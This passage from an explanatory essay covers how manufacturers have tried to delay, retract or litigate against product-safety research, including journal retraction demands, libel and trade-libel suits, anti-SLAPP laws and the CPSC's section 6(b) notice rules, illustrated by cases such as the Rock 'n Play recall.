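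The government appealed. In February 2012, while the appeal was pending, MARG's lawyer, Henry Chajet of Patton Boggs, wrote to at least four journals. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Mining Industry Threatens Journals To Keep Diesel Exposure Data Secret* (2012), he advised them against "publication or other distribution" of the data and drafts. The Manitoban, a student newspaper, quoted a passage in which he asked editors to consider the "impact and consequences" of publishing. One recipient, *Occupational and Environmental Medicine*, had never considered a paper from the study. Its editor, Dana Loomis, called the letter "vague but threatening" and doubted that the court's decision applied to a British journal.

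In the passages that reporters quoted, Chajet did not identify any error in the papers. In his defence, a court order then in force required the government to warn the journals against publishing them. But the order applied to the government, and the journals were not parties to the case.

The appeals court suspended the contempt order on 29 February, as DieselNet reported, and the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* published the two results papers within days. In May the court threw out the contempt finding. It held that sending a manuscript for confidential peer review is not a public release, and that the 2001 order had never entitled MARG to the drafts. It also noted that Haik had given no reasons for the finding.

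One of the papers, *The Diesel Exhaust in Miners study* (2012), compared 198 workers who had died of lung cancer with 562 similar workers. After adjustment for smoking, the most heavily exposed had about three times the risk of the least exposed (95 percent confidence interval 1.33 to 7.69). Among those who had never smoked, the most exposed third had about seven times the risk of the least exposed, but this figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 1.5 to 37. The other paper followed the whole workforce and found a fivefold risk among heavily exposed underground workers, according to ISHN's *Exposure to diesel exhaust linked to lung cancer death in miners*.

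The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, was due to reconsider diesel exhaust that June. The agency moved it from "probably carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic to humans", and the miners study was influential in the decision. If the journal had held the papers for another four months, the agency probably could not have used them.

The clearest delays MARG caused lasted months. News reports tended to mention the study's 20 years, but most of that time went into the research. The first four papers waited seven months between acceptance and publication, though some of that was probably ordinary production time. The last three were nearly ready in May 2011 and could have lost up to nine months, though two of them were still in peer review at the start of that period. The early litigation may also have slowed the start of the study, but I would not put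 a number on that delay.

MARG's best argument was about the data. Chajet told the Center for Public Integrity that the coalition wanted the miners and companies in the study to know how the researchers had reached their results. The appeals court had accepted years earlier that mine operators had a stake in the study, since an invalid one could lead to needlessly strict rules. This is a good reason to let outside experts reanalyse the data, and they later did.

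Crump, Van Landingham and colleagues (2015), in *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer*, got results similar to the original ones until they adjusted for radon, a radioactive gas found in some mines, which greatly weakened the link. Two of the four authors worked for consulting firms. Möhner (2016), in *The hidden impact of a healthy-worker effect*, pointed out that the main analysis of the whole workforce had shown no link until the researchers separated underground from surface workers. But a panel at the Health Effects Institute, which the US government and the motor industry jointly fund, judged the original study sound enough to use in estimating risks. The critics could make their points, which were serious, without delaying the papers.

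### Demands for retraction

Once a paper is published, a company can't keep its findings secret, but a retraction would still discredit them. In March 2012 Robert Hauser, a cardiologist in Minneapolis, published a paper in the journal *Heart Rhythm* about the Riata and Riata ST, two models of lead, the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The manufacturer, St. Jude Medical, had stopped selling the leads in December 2010 over safety concerns, but thousands of patients still had them. Hauser's team searched the FDA's public database of device problems. They attributed 22 deaths to failures of the St. Jude leads and five to failures of a Medtronic lead, the Quattro Secure, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Managing Editor of Medical Journal Says St. Jude's Retraction*.

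St. Jude asked the journal to retract the paper. MPR News' *St. Jude Medical wants retraction from health journal* (2012) reported that the company's staff had spent more than 300 hours trying and failing to replicate the results. The company said that Hauser had badly undercounted deaths among patients with the Medtronic lead, and it posted records of 377 of them, according to a headline listed by RAPS (2012), a society for regulatory professionals. Cardiac Rhythm News' *St Jude Medical disputes study's findings on Riata and Riata ST leads* recounts the company's argument that the comparison was unfair and that Hauser should have compared the Riata with another recalled lead, such as Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, which had about 1,200 death reports.

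The journal's editor, Douglas Zipes, told the Star Tribune (*Medical journal rejects St. Jude retraction request*, 2012) that a retraction was "not going to happen", because the paper had gone through extensive peer review. That was a weak answer to a complaint about counting, since reviewers rarely repeat a database search. But St. Jude's figures did not settle the matter either. A death report shows that a patient with the lead died, not that the lead failed and killed the patient. Comparing the Riata with a lead still on sale also helps doctors judge whether it was worse than the alternatives. The dispute warranted a published letter and a reply, with both sides' case lists attached. The publicity did not obviously help St. Jude, whose shares fell 10 percent in the week after its request, according to the Star Tribune.

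The German company Fresenius Kabi had a stronger factual complaint, about the Danish starch trial, but handled it worse. In June 2012, Anders Perner of Copenhagen University Hospital and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 51 percent of patients with severe sepsis who were given hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid for restoring blood volume, had died after 90 days, compared with 43 percent of those given a simple salt solution. The company threatened Perner with a compensation claim worth millions, according to ScienceNordic's *Pharma giant threatens Danish scientist*.

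Grant explained in *Kerfuffle Over Antishock Drug Paper* that the paper had left a digit off the number describing the starch product's chemical structure. It gave the number as 0.4, which matched Fresenius Kabi's product, but the trial had used another company's, with a value of 0.42. A manufacturer has every right to insist that a paper not blame its product for the effects of a competitor's. The journal corrected the number, and the finding did not change. Discover remarked that the trial now showed harm from a very similar product. Fresenius Kabi later denied that it had threatened to sue, according to BioSpace's *Will Doctor Tell Fresenius Kabi AG "I Told You So?"*. A short email to the editor would probably have got the same correction.

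The manufacturer that sent cease-and-desist letters over the comparison of 43 glucose meter systems had less success. The journal's editors kept the paper and responded with an editorial that, as Ziegler and colleagues recount, called the attempt an "unbelievable (and stupid) move".

In 2018 the medical device company DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, objected to a paper by David Egilman and colleagues that criticised a company study of the Pinnacle hip implant. DePuy had used the implant's survival rate from that study in its marketing, although a company vice president had said the figure did not accurately reflect the data from the study sites. Jim Lesko, the company's director of biostatistics for medical devices, sent the journal a six-page letter alleging numerous factual errors. He demanded that the journal either retract the paper or publish the letter, according to MassDevice's *J&J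 seeks retraction of paper critical of Pinnacle hip study*. The company later backed away from that ultimatum, and the paper remains in print.

The request to publish the letter was reasonable. Lesko also pointed out that Egilman and other authors had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits over the implant. Readers should know that, but COPE's criteria support retraction for a conflict of interest only if it is major and the authors failed to disclose it. Barring expert witnesses from publishing would also exclude some of the few outsiders who have read a company's internal documents.

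In all four cases the journal kept the paper. These cases are not a fair sample, because they all became public. If an editor rejects a manuscript after a lawyer's letter, outsiders may never hear of it.

### When the complaint is sound

Fresenius Kabi later had a stronger case over a second starch trial, CHEST, which it had helped to sponsor. The company said it had found problems in how the investigators handled data on side effects, but they refused to give it the full data. Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, asked in an editorial whether academics should be able to withhold data in this way, according to HealthManagement's *CHEST Trial*. Researchers who object when companies withhold data from them are in a poor position to withhold data from companies. The *New England Journal of Medicine* eventually published a correction, which a doctor who had received lecture fees from the company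 criticized in a letter to *The BMJ*.

Manufacturers can also fairly complain that journals are slow to correct errors. *Consumer Reports* withdrew its mistaken car seat ratings within two weeks, but *Injury Prevention* took 22 months to retract its paper after Dorel's expert first wrote. The magazine could act quickly because it controlled its own tests, whereas the journal had to wait for the authors to redo an analysis from years earlier. Still, *Injury Prevention* could easily have published an expression of concern at the start, and it took 16 months to do so.

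The retraction of a paper on genetically modified maize is harder to judge, because the study was weak and Monsanto, which made the maize, was also working against it. In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen and colleagues reported in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* that rats fed the maize or Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup developed more tumours and died earlier. The study lasted two years and used 200 rats in groups of ten. This strain often develops tumours in old age, so with such small groups a few extra deaths could easily be due to chance. The European Food Safety Authority found the design and analysis inadequate, and six French national academies dismissed the study.

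The editor, Wallace Hayes, examined the raw data and retracted the paper in November 2013. He found no fraud but judged the results inconclusive. That was an odd reason to retract it, since COPE's test for retraction was clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, and journals publish many inconclusive studies. Séralini's team republished the paper in another journal in 2014.

In 2017, lawyers suing Monsanto released internal documents. In one, a company scientist took credit for encouraging outside experts to send critical letters to the journal. Another showed that Hayes had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto shortly before the paper appeared. Hayes said that the company had played no part in the retraction and had paid him only after he left the journal.

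The scientific criticism would have been just as strong without Monsanto's help, and readers who ignored the rat study missed little. But the editor had a financial tie to the complainant and should have passed the decision to someone else, as COPE's current guidelines advise. His involvement gave Séralini's supporters a reason to distrust a verdict that was broadly right about the science.

The same court documents suggested that Monsanto employees had secretly helped write a review, published in 2000, that found Roundup safe. The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the documents came out.

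## Lawsuits against authors and journals

When an editor refuses to retract a paper, a manufacturer can sue the journal, the authors or both. It can also sue a scientist over a talk or an interview, as GE Healthcare and NMT Medical did in London.

### What the company has to prove

*Defamation* law protects the reputation of a person or company, and *trade libel* law protects the reputation of a product. Writing that a drug does not work could be trade libel, while writing that its maker hid the evidence could be defamation.

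A company that sues for trade libel in New Jersey must prove that the defendant published a false allegation about its product, acted with malice, and caused the company to lose money, according to FindLaw's text of *Pacira BioSciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* Malice means, roughly, that the defendant knew the allegation was false or did not care whether it was.

English law places a heavier burden on the author. Under the UK's *Defamation Act 2013*, a company suing for defamation must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, but it does not have to prove that the statement is false. The author must prove that the statement is substantially true or establish another defence, such as honest opinion.

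The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets a company sue over false or misleading descriptions of fact in advertising. Such suits mainly threaten competitors, since a university scientist usually has nothing to sell, but a competitor may have paid for the scientist's study.

### Why a failed suit still deters

A defendant has to hire lawyers as soon as the suit arrives, perhaps years before a judgment. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so an author who wins can still lose a lot of money. In England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs, which helps an author who wins against a solvent company but means that an author who loses may have to pay for both legal teams.

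When a case ends matters nearly as much as who wins. An American defendant can file a *motion to dismiss*. The judge then assumes the company's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If not, the case ends before *discovery*, the expensive stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendants in the two leading American cases on scientific papers both won this way, but each case still lasted more than a year.

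### ONY v. Cornerstone

Premature babies often lack surfactant, a substance in the lungs that helps oxygen pass into the blood. Doctors treat them with surfactant from animals. ONY makes Infasurf from cattle, and the Italian company Chiesi makes a competing surfactant, Curosurf, from pigs.

In 2006 Chiesi hired a firm called Premier to build a database of treated babies and compare the products, and hired doctors to present the results. In May 2007 the doctors told a conference that death rates were 20 percent lower with Curosurf, and that October they told another that hospital stays were 15 percent shorter. In 2011 three of the doctors and a Premier employee published the comparison of deaths, but not of hospital stays, in the *Journal of Perinatology*. They reported that babies given Infasurf were 49.6 percent more likely to die than babies given Curosurf.

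ONY argued that this omission hid a flaw. Babies who are healthier before treatment are more likely to survive and may go home sooner. ONY said the shorter stays showed that the Curosurf babies had been healthier before treatment, which would explain the difference in deaths. ONY also pointed out that two of the authors held editorial posts at the journal. It alleged that one of the two peer reviewers had opposed publication and that the editor-in-chief had broken the tie. Chiesi and its American distributor, Cornerstone, had paid to make the paper free to read and then cited it in promotional material.

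ONY asked the journal for a retraction and, in December 2011, sued for false advertising, interference with its business, and injurious falsehood, a claim much like trade libel. A trial judge dismissed the suit in May 2012.

The federal appeals court in New York agreed. Judge Gerard Lynch (2013), in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.*, accepted that a scientific conclusion is in principle a matter of fact, which evidence can support or refute. But Lynch reasoned that such conclusions are always provisional, that other scientists can test them, and that judges are badly equipped to referee the argument. The law should therefore treat them much like opinions, which generally cannot be grounds for damages. This protection applies when:

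- the data are not fraudulent;
- the authors accurately describe their data and methods; and
- there is legitimate scientific disagreement about the subject.

The rule does not cover fabricated data, because even expert readers could not easily detect them. Lynch also suggested that a company would have a weaker defense if it distorted a paper's findings in its advertising. ONY had not alleged that the data were fabricated or that the advertising distorted the findings.

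ONY's complaint still had some force, because a competitor had paid for the database, hired the authors and used the paper to sell its own product. Lynch gave weight to the authors' disclosure of Chiesi's sponsorship and their own consulting work, and to their statement that differences in dose might explain the result. But readers cannot learn from a funding disclosure which results the authors left out. And because the case ended before discovery, ONY could not search for documents showing whether the omission was deliberate. Such documents can matter, as the lawsuits against Monsanto showed.

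The ruling was probably right anyway. ONY could make its point about hospital stays in print, and the journal eventually published letters from the company's officers and the authors' reply. If the court had let ONY's suit continue, manufacturers could have demanded the files of any scientist who left out a variable, including scientists with no sponsor.

The ruling protects a company less when it turns a study into sales material. Thomas Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving "Scientific Debates"*, thought the central holding was sound but warned that its sweeping language could cause trouble if courts extended it. In 2014 another appeals court allowed the chemical company Eastman to sue over scientific claims in a competitor's sales brochures, stressing that Eastman was not suing over a journal article.

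### Pacira v. American Society of Anesthesiologists

Exparel is a long-acting local anaesthetic that doctors give during surgery to control pain afterwards. It brought in nearly all of Pacira BioSciences' revenue. The American Medical Association, which supported the journal in court, noted that Exparel cost up to 100 times more than the alternatives.

In February 2021 *Anesthesiology*, the journal of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, stated on its cover that the drug was "not superior" to standard local anaesthetics. The issue contained an analysis that pooled nine randomised studies, a review of 76 trials, and an editorial. The society also offered a podcast and a training course based on the articles.

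Pacira sued the society, the editor and the authors for trade libel. It alleged that the pooled analysis used a flawed method and picked studies that disfavoured Exparel, and that the review ignored favourable ones. It also said that two of the review's authors had not disclosed financial conflicts of interest.

The trial judge dismissed the case, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the dismissal in March 2023. Applying New Jersey law, the court considered the statements' content, verifiability, and context.

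On the content of the statements, the court treated "not superior" and "inferior" as loose comparisons, similar to a car maker's boast about its paintwork. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because superiority has a precise statistical meaning in a drug trial and anaesthetists would have read it that way.

On verifiability, the court distinguished between whether a statement can be true or false and whether it rests on reliable evidence. It held that Pacira was really attacking the reliability of the evidence, which is a matter for other scientists. It also noted that the authors had presented their conclusions as tentative and listed the limitations of their work.

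The argument from context is stronger. The journal's readers were specialists who could see the data and methods, so they could judge the conclusions themselves.

The court declined to hold that scientific statements in journals are always immune. It said that a company might sue over falsified data, and cited a case in which this protection did not block a claim by the fitness company CrossFit, because a jury could have found that a journal article's data were fabricated. Undisclosed conflicts of interest do not remove the protection, but they could help prove malice if a case went further.

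The court also mentioned another court's view that a statement may be verifiable if scientists have reached a consensus on the issue. On that view, an author who disputes a consensus could be more exposed to a lawsuit than one who joins an open debate. This matters for safety research because the first report of a danger often contradicts what most specialists think.

After losing the lawsuit, Pacira BioSciences (2023) told investors that the court had regarded the findings as "scientific opinion versus scientific fact". That was accurate, but an investor could easily have taken it to mean that the findings were weak.

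### Two suits in London

In 2006 Henrik Thomsen, a radiologist in Copenhagen, learned that 20 kidney patients at his hospital had developed nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a painful and sometimes fatal disease. All had received Omniscan, a GE Healthcare drug that makes MRI scans clearer. The hospital switched to another product and saw no new cases.

Thomsen described this experience at a conference in Oxford in October 2007. *A libel lawsuit has succeeded in silencing a Danish radiologist* cites his lawyer as saying that the talk lasted 10 to 15 minutes and that 30 to 40 people heard it. In February 2008 a trade magazine with about 1,000 readers in England published an article under his name. GE sued him for libel over both the talk and the article, seeking damages, its legal costs and an injunction against repeating the statements. By June 2009 GE's lawyers put those costs at more than £380,000.

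GE said that it did not dispute Thomsen's science, and it did not sue over his peer-reviewed paper on the drug. It objected to his accusation that it had concealed information from regulators, and said it had spent months asking him for a retraction and an apology before it sued. The distinction between his science and his accusation was GE's best argument, because a judge can more easily decide whether a company concealed information than whether a drug causes a disease. But GE had also publicly accused Thomsen of saying things he knew were untrue, and he planned to countersue over that, according to Index on Censorship's *Libel* (2010).

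GE and Thomsen settled in February 2010 on undisclosed terms. In their joint statement, reproduced in Carter-Ruck's *Henrik Thomsen* (2010), Thomsen said he had not meant to suggest that GE sold Omniscan knowing it might cause the disease. He stood by his view that the disease was associated with the chemistry of this class of drugs, and GE accepted that he had spoken in good faith. ProPublica reported that patients had by then filed some 500 lawsuits in US federal courts over such drugs, most involving Omniscan. The suit against Thomsen affected more than the statements GE objected to. According to Index on Censorship, he said he would stop publishing his research in the UK for fear of being sued.

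Peter Wilmshurst, a British cardiologist, helped lead a trial of STARFlex, an implant for closing a hole in the heart. Its maker, the American company NMT Medical, hoped closing the hole would cure migraine. Three of 74 patients who received the implant became free of migraine, compared with three of 73 who had a sham operation.

Wilmshurst questioned the data at a meeting in the United States, and an American cardiology website published his comments. NMT sued him in London in 2007, and sued him again after he discussed the case on BBC radio. It did not sue the website, its reporter or the BBC. The website and the BBC could presumably have paid for a proper defence. A company that wanted only to clear its name would have had good reason to sue them too.

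*Written evidence submitted by Dr Peter Wilmshurst*, a submission to Parliament, states that NMT objected to full reporting of the results. Wilmshurst said the published paper left out disputed findings on how well the implant worked, as well as cases in which it had come loose in the heart. He had refused to be named as an author. This is his own account, and no court decided who was right. But 18 months after the paper appeared, the journal *Circulation* published a new version with a 700-word correction and four pages of extra data.

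The suits lasted nearly four years. In November 2010 the court ordered NMT to deposit £200,000 towards Wilmshurst's costs in case he won. NMT ran out of money and closed in April 2011, so he won by default. *Heart doc Wilmshurst wins libel battle by default* (Ponsford, 2011) recounts that he told Press Gazette in December 2010 that he had spent more than £100,000 of his own money. In April 2011 he told Index on Censorship that the figure was hundreds of thousands of pounds, plus about £200,000 under a fee agreement with his lawyers. He did not know how much he would get back.

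### England's protection for peer-reviewed work

These cases helped persuade Parliament to change the law. Section 6 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a statement on a scientific or academic matter in a scientific or academic journal if the editor and at least one expert independently reviewed its merit before publication. Engineering journals count too, according to the government's notes on the Act. Fair and accurate summaries published elsewhere are also protected. A company can defeat the protection by proving malice.

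No court considered section 6 until 2024, and the case did not involve a manufacturer. Two critics of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, sued the publisher of the *Mail on Sunday* over articles that portrayed them as liars. According to CMS's *Defamation update part two*, the judge held that reviewers must be independent of a paper's authors but not of the journal, and that newspapers can also rely on section 6. In its judgment, *Harcombe v ANL* (2024), the High Court found that section 6 protected nearly everything the newspaper had reported from a scientific paper, but rejected the newspaper's separate defence that it had reasonably believed publication to be in the public interest. The publisher later apologised and paid damages.

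Section 6 would not have protected Thomsen or Wilmshurst, because neither company sued over a peer-reviewed paper. The Act also protects fair reports of scientific conferences, but this would more clearly help a journalist reporting on Thomsen's talk than Thomsen himself. Another section makes it harder to sue foreigners in England, which would not have helped Wilmshurst because he lived there.

The requirement of serious financial loss might have helped both men more. GE Healthcare had annual sales of $17 billion and would have struggled to show that a short talk to 40 people had caused it such a loss. NMT was a small company that depended on its implants, so it would have had a better chance of showing one.

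### Anti-SLAPP laws

A *SLAPP*, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to burden a critic with legal costs, whether or not it can succeed. Anti-SLAPP laws are designed to end such suits early and make the claimant pay the defendant's costs.

In the United States, anti-SLAPP laws are mostly state laws. Nine states have passed or strengthened one since the start of 2025, according to Mondaq's *Anti-SLAPP Laws On The Rise*, and eight of them adopted the same model statute. Under it, a defendant can ask for a quick dismissal, the rest of the case stops while the judge decides, and a defendant who wins recovers legal fees. This reduces the cost of defending against a weak suit, which is the main reason such suits deter people. But it is unclear how far federal courts will apply the new state procedures, and both ONY and Pacira sued in federal court. Coverage also varies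 by state, and the Illinois law probably does not protect people whom companies sue over product reviews.

In April 2024, the European Union adopted a directive requiring member states to provide similar safeguards. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and to order a claimant to deposit money for the defendant's costs. They can also impose penalties if a suit is abusive. The directive covers academic work on matters of public interest.

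European Law Blog's *Abusing the Courts to Silence the Public* describes two large gaps in the EU's anti-SLAPP directive. The directive applies only to cases with a cross-border element, unless a country chooses to go further. It also lets each country define "manifestly unfounded", so a suit with a weak but arguable case may survive until trial. A manufacturer with a large legal department can usually find something arguable in a scientific paper.

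Most of the 26 countries bound by the EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive also missed the deadline of 7 May 2026 for putting it into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists finished legislation in only seven: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. On 15 July the European Commission began proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

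The directive also lets people in the EU claim damages at home if someone brings a SLAPP against them in a non-EU country. In June 2026 an Amsterdam court held that Greenpeace could not use this rule against American suits that began before the directive took effect, as Mondaq's *Amsterdam District Court Renders Interim Judgment In International Anti-SLAPP Dispute* reports. A Danish scientist in Thomsen's position could not rely on the rule either, because Denmark has opted out of the directive.

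### Reports published outside journals

Section 6 does not protect reports that consumer magazines, test laboratories and most outside AI testers publish themselves, however careful the work, because no journal editor has reviewed them. If sued in England, their authors would have to rely on the defences of truth, honest opinion or public interest.

American law is less strict about where a report appears, but its audience matters. *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* (Rebecca Tushnet, 2023) observes that courts seem to treat scientific claims as opinion when they reach experts along with the details, and as fact when they appear in consumer advertising. A safety report for the public fits neither category, so the same sentence about a car seat might count as opinion in a journal but as fact in a magazine.

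Popular reports can also be protected, however. In 1985 the Philadelphia court protected CBS's statements about the dangers of a company's tyre rims because the audience could evaluate the facts behind them. An evaluator who publishes online can strengthen this defence by releasing the full data and methods and stating the limitations. These steps would not have helped against GE's complaint, which concerned what the company knew about its drug. A tester who has evidence only about a product should avoid guessing what its maker knew.

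## Laws that make a regulator consult the manufacturer before it warns the public

A government agency is harder to frighten with a lawsuit than Thomsen or Wilmshurst, because it has its own publicly funded lawyers. But a legislature can give manufacturers a formal say before the agency warns the public. Section 6(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 does this for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees toys, cribs, furniture, treadmills and thousands of other products. Before CPSC names a company, it normally has to show the company what it plans to release and wait for comments. Critics say this amounts to a veto and has led to deaths, while defenders say it gives companies a short hearing that the agency can cut to a day.

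### What CPSC has to do

The duty applies when the public could readily work out from the information who made the product. A warning about one brand of crib triggers it, but a warning about cribs in general does not. The steps, from the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, are:

1. CPSC sends the company a summary of the information at least 15 days before release.
2. The company may comment. If it asks, CPSC must publish its comments, or a summary of them, alongside the information.
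3. CPSC takes "reasonable steps" to make sure that the information is accurate, that releasing it is fair in the circumstances, and that the release serves the purposes of the Act.
4. If the company says a document is inaccurate and CPSC decides to release it anyway, CPSC gives at least five more days' notice.
5. Before the release date, the company may ask a federal court to block the release. The court may do so if CPSC failed to take the reasonable steps.
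6. If CPSC later finds that it released inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must publish a retraction in an equivalent manner.

The right to sue is narrow. The judge decides only whether CPSC checked its facts properly, which is a much easier test for the agency to pass than proving the product is dangerous.

CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it, and the statute sets no minimum. It can skip the steps before release if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule the agency enforces, or if it has asked a court to declare the product imminently hazardous. It can also skip them for information from a formal rulemaking or legal proceeding.

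A stricter rule covers what companies report about their own products. A manufacturer must tell CPSC when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. Even if that report lists deaths, CPSC may not publish it unless the company agrees or CPSC accepts a settlement such as a recall plan, files a formal complaint, believes the product breaks a rule, or finds that public health and safety require publication.

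The calendar below shows the fastest that each path can go.

| Step | Emergency | No objection | Company sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC sends the summary | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Comments due | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| CPSC says it will release anyway | | | Day 15 |
| Company sues and CPSC requests a fast hearing | | | Day 19 |
| Release, or the court's decision | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 49 |

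The emergency column uses the 24 hours that CPSC has allowed in practice. The last column assumes that CPSC answers the company's comments on the day they arrive, which is optimistic, since the statute gives it no deadline. The court has 30 days to rule if CPSC asks for a fast hearing on health and safety grounds, and an appeal could take longer. Suing over accuracy does not stop the release by itself, because the judge has to order that. (For a claimed trade secret, CPSC must wait until the court has ruled on a request for a stay.)

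A contested release could therefore take as little as seven weeks. The longer delays tend to come before day 0, while CPSC investigates and negotiates with the company. The statute sets no limit on that period.

### How the section grew

The original section required CPSC to give companies 30 days' notice and to issue a retraction if it made a mistake. Companies had reason to want both, because in 1973 CPSC wrongly included two plastic balls made by Marlin Toy Products, a small Wisconsin company, on a list of banned toys, and Marlin lost most of its toy business.

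In the 1970s the publisher of *Consumer Reports* and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked CPSC for accident reports that television makers had submitted. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. CPSC argued that section 6(b) covered only information it released on its own initiative. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and applied the section to requested records too.

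The ruling created a lot of paperwork. *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a Public Citizen report calling for repeal, says that when someone requests a document naming 20 companies, CPSC sends each company a copy with the other 19 names blacked out and waits for the replies. In 2014 it sent companies 6,639 notices, nearly all by post, and in 203 instances wrote again to say it was overruling a claim of inaccuracy. These figures do not show how often CPSC gave way, since many companies may not have objected.

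Congress rewrote the section in 1981, after the Reagan administration had tried to abolish the agency. It added the second notice, gave companies the right to sue and to have their comments published, and made companies' own reports secret. In 2008 Congress partly loosened the restrictions. It cut the notice periods from 30 and 10 days to 15 and 5, created the fast court hearing, and widened the exemption for products that break safety rules. It also let CPSC publish a company's own report after making a health and safety finding. Since then, CPSC has had a quick legal way to issue almost any urgent warning.

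### The Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play in October 2009. It held a baby on its back at a 30-degree slope, although paediatricians advised that babies should sleep flat. The company had consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician. It eventually sold about 4.7 million of them.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021). Committee staff wrote it for the Democratic chairwoman, and it recommends repealing section 6(b), but it quotes many internal documents from the company and the agency. The number of deaths that officials and the company cited rose as follows.

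| Date | Event | Deaths cited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Fisher-Price learns of a death in 2011 | 1 |
| 16 February 2018 | Fisher-Price reports to CPSC in confidence | 14 (CPSC staff counted 17) |
| 31 May 2018 | CPSC issues an alert on "inclined sleep products", naming no brand | No figure for the Rock 'n Play |
| 5 April 2019 | CPSC names the Rock 'n Play | 10 since 2015, all after babies rolled over |
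| 12 April 2019 | Recall | More than 30 |
| January 2023 | CPSC and Fisher-Price announce the recall again | About 100 |

The last total comes from *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric* (2023). Fisher-Price said it could not confirm some of the reports, according to WAFB's *Fisher-Price again announces recall of Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023).

At a meeting with CPSC in April 2018, Fisher-Price presented an analysis by the consulting firm Exponent that found a lower risk of death in the Rock 'n Play than in cribs. CPSC did not accept it. Exponent had estimated the number of cribs from sales, but families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand, so the analysis undercounted the cribs in use and made each one look more dangerous. Fisher-Price also argued that many of the deaths could not be blamed on the product because they involved soft bedding or existing illness, or because too little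 was known about them.

CPSC also did not think it had enough data to call the product a hazard. It hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher in Arkansas, to study how babies move on a slope. Mannen's team reported in September 2019 that none of the inclined sleepers it tested was safe for sleep. The study cost $248,000, and nobody had done a similar study in the nearly ten years the product had been on sale.

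While the research continued, parents had only the May 2018 alert, which told them to use the straps. As Gregg points out, "inclined sleeper" is a trade term, and few parents would have known that it meant the product they were using.

CPSC then exposed the deaths by accident. Its staff had sent *Consumer Reports* injury data on three dates between December 2017 and February 2019 without removing the companies' names, according to CPSC's *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure*. The magazine found at least 29 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play and asked CPSC for comment on 1 April 2019. CPSC told it to return or destroy the data. The magazine refused "in the interest of consumer safety", according to ISHN's *Safety agency probes data breach amid complaints about muzzling of hazard information*. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data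 Breach* (2020) found that CPSC had mistakenly sent restricted data to 556 recipients since 2010. It attributed the disclosures to mismanagement and incompetence, and found no evidence of a deliberate leak.

On the day the magazine called, CPSC sent Fisher-Price a draft warning for parents to stop using the product as soon as a baby turned three months old or could roll over. It gave the company 24 hours to comment. On 4 April Fisher-Price asked CPSC to drop the age limit and offered a recall that would give owners a new warning label but no refund. CPSC kept the age limit, published the warning on 5 April and insisted on discussing refunds. The company agreed to a full recall a week later.

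In April 2019, CPSC used its emergency power to name the product four days after notifying the company, according to the committee staff's own timeline. This contradicts the staff's statement that the law had prevented CPSC from releasing anything about the deaths without long and costly litigation. CPSC had held the emergency power since 2008, and the staff report does not describe any earlier named warning that Fisher-Price blocked.

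The law still probably contributed to the delay. Robert Kaye, CPSC's head of compliance, told the committee that the agency acted when it did because of Mannen's early findings, new reports of deaths, and the data sent to *Consumer Reports*. A careful regulator might well wait for the first two. But a regulator without section 6(b) could have named the Rock 'n Play in the May 2018 alert and said that it was still investigating. For CPSC, leaving the name out was easier, because naming the product would have required it to notify the manufacturer and hear objections first. CPSC also needed either the company's consent or a formal finding of urgency to publish the company's own death reports.

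We can't tell from the totals how many babies died because of the delay, since many reports reached CPSC long after the deaths. A named warning in 2018 would not have prevented every death. At least eight babies died in the product even after the recall, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). The documents show that neither side was planning a recall before the magazine called. The staff report suggests that without the leak the product might still have been on sale in 2021, but that seems unlikely because Mannen's report was due within months.

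### Peloton's treadmill

Two years later CPSC moved faster against a company that openly refused to cooperate. In March 2021 the exercise company Peloton disclosed that a child had died in an accident involving its Tread+ treadmill. On 17 April CPSC issued a *unilateral warning*, which is a warning issued without the manufacturer's agreement. CPSC told families with small children or pets to stop using the machine, and cited 39 incidents in which the treadmill had pulled in people, pets or objects. The warning included CPSC's finding that public health and safety required a quick warning.

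Peloton called the announcement inaccurate and misleading. It said owners could keep using the treadmill if they followed the safety instructions, which included keeping children away and removing the safety key after use. But CPSC had already noted in its warning that at least one accident reportedly happened while a parent was running on the machine, so locking it between workouts would not remove the danger.

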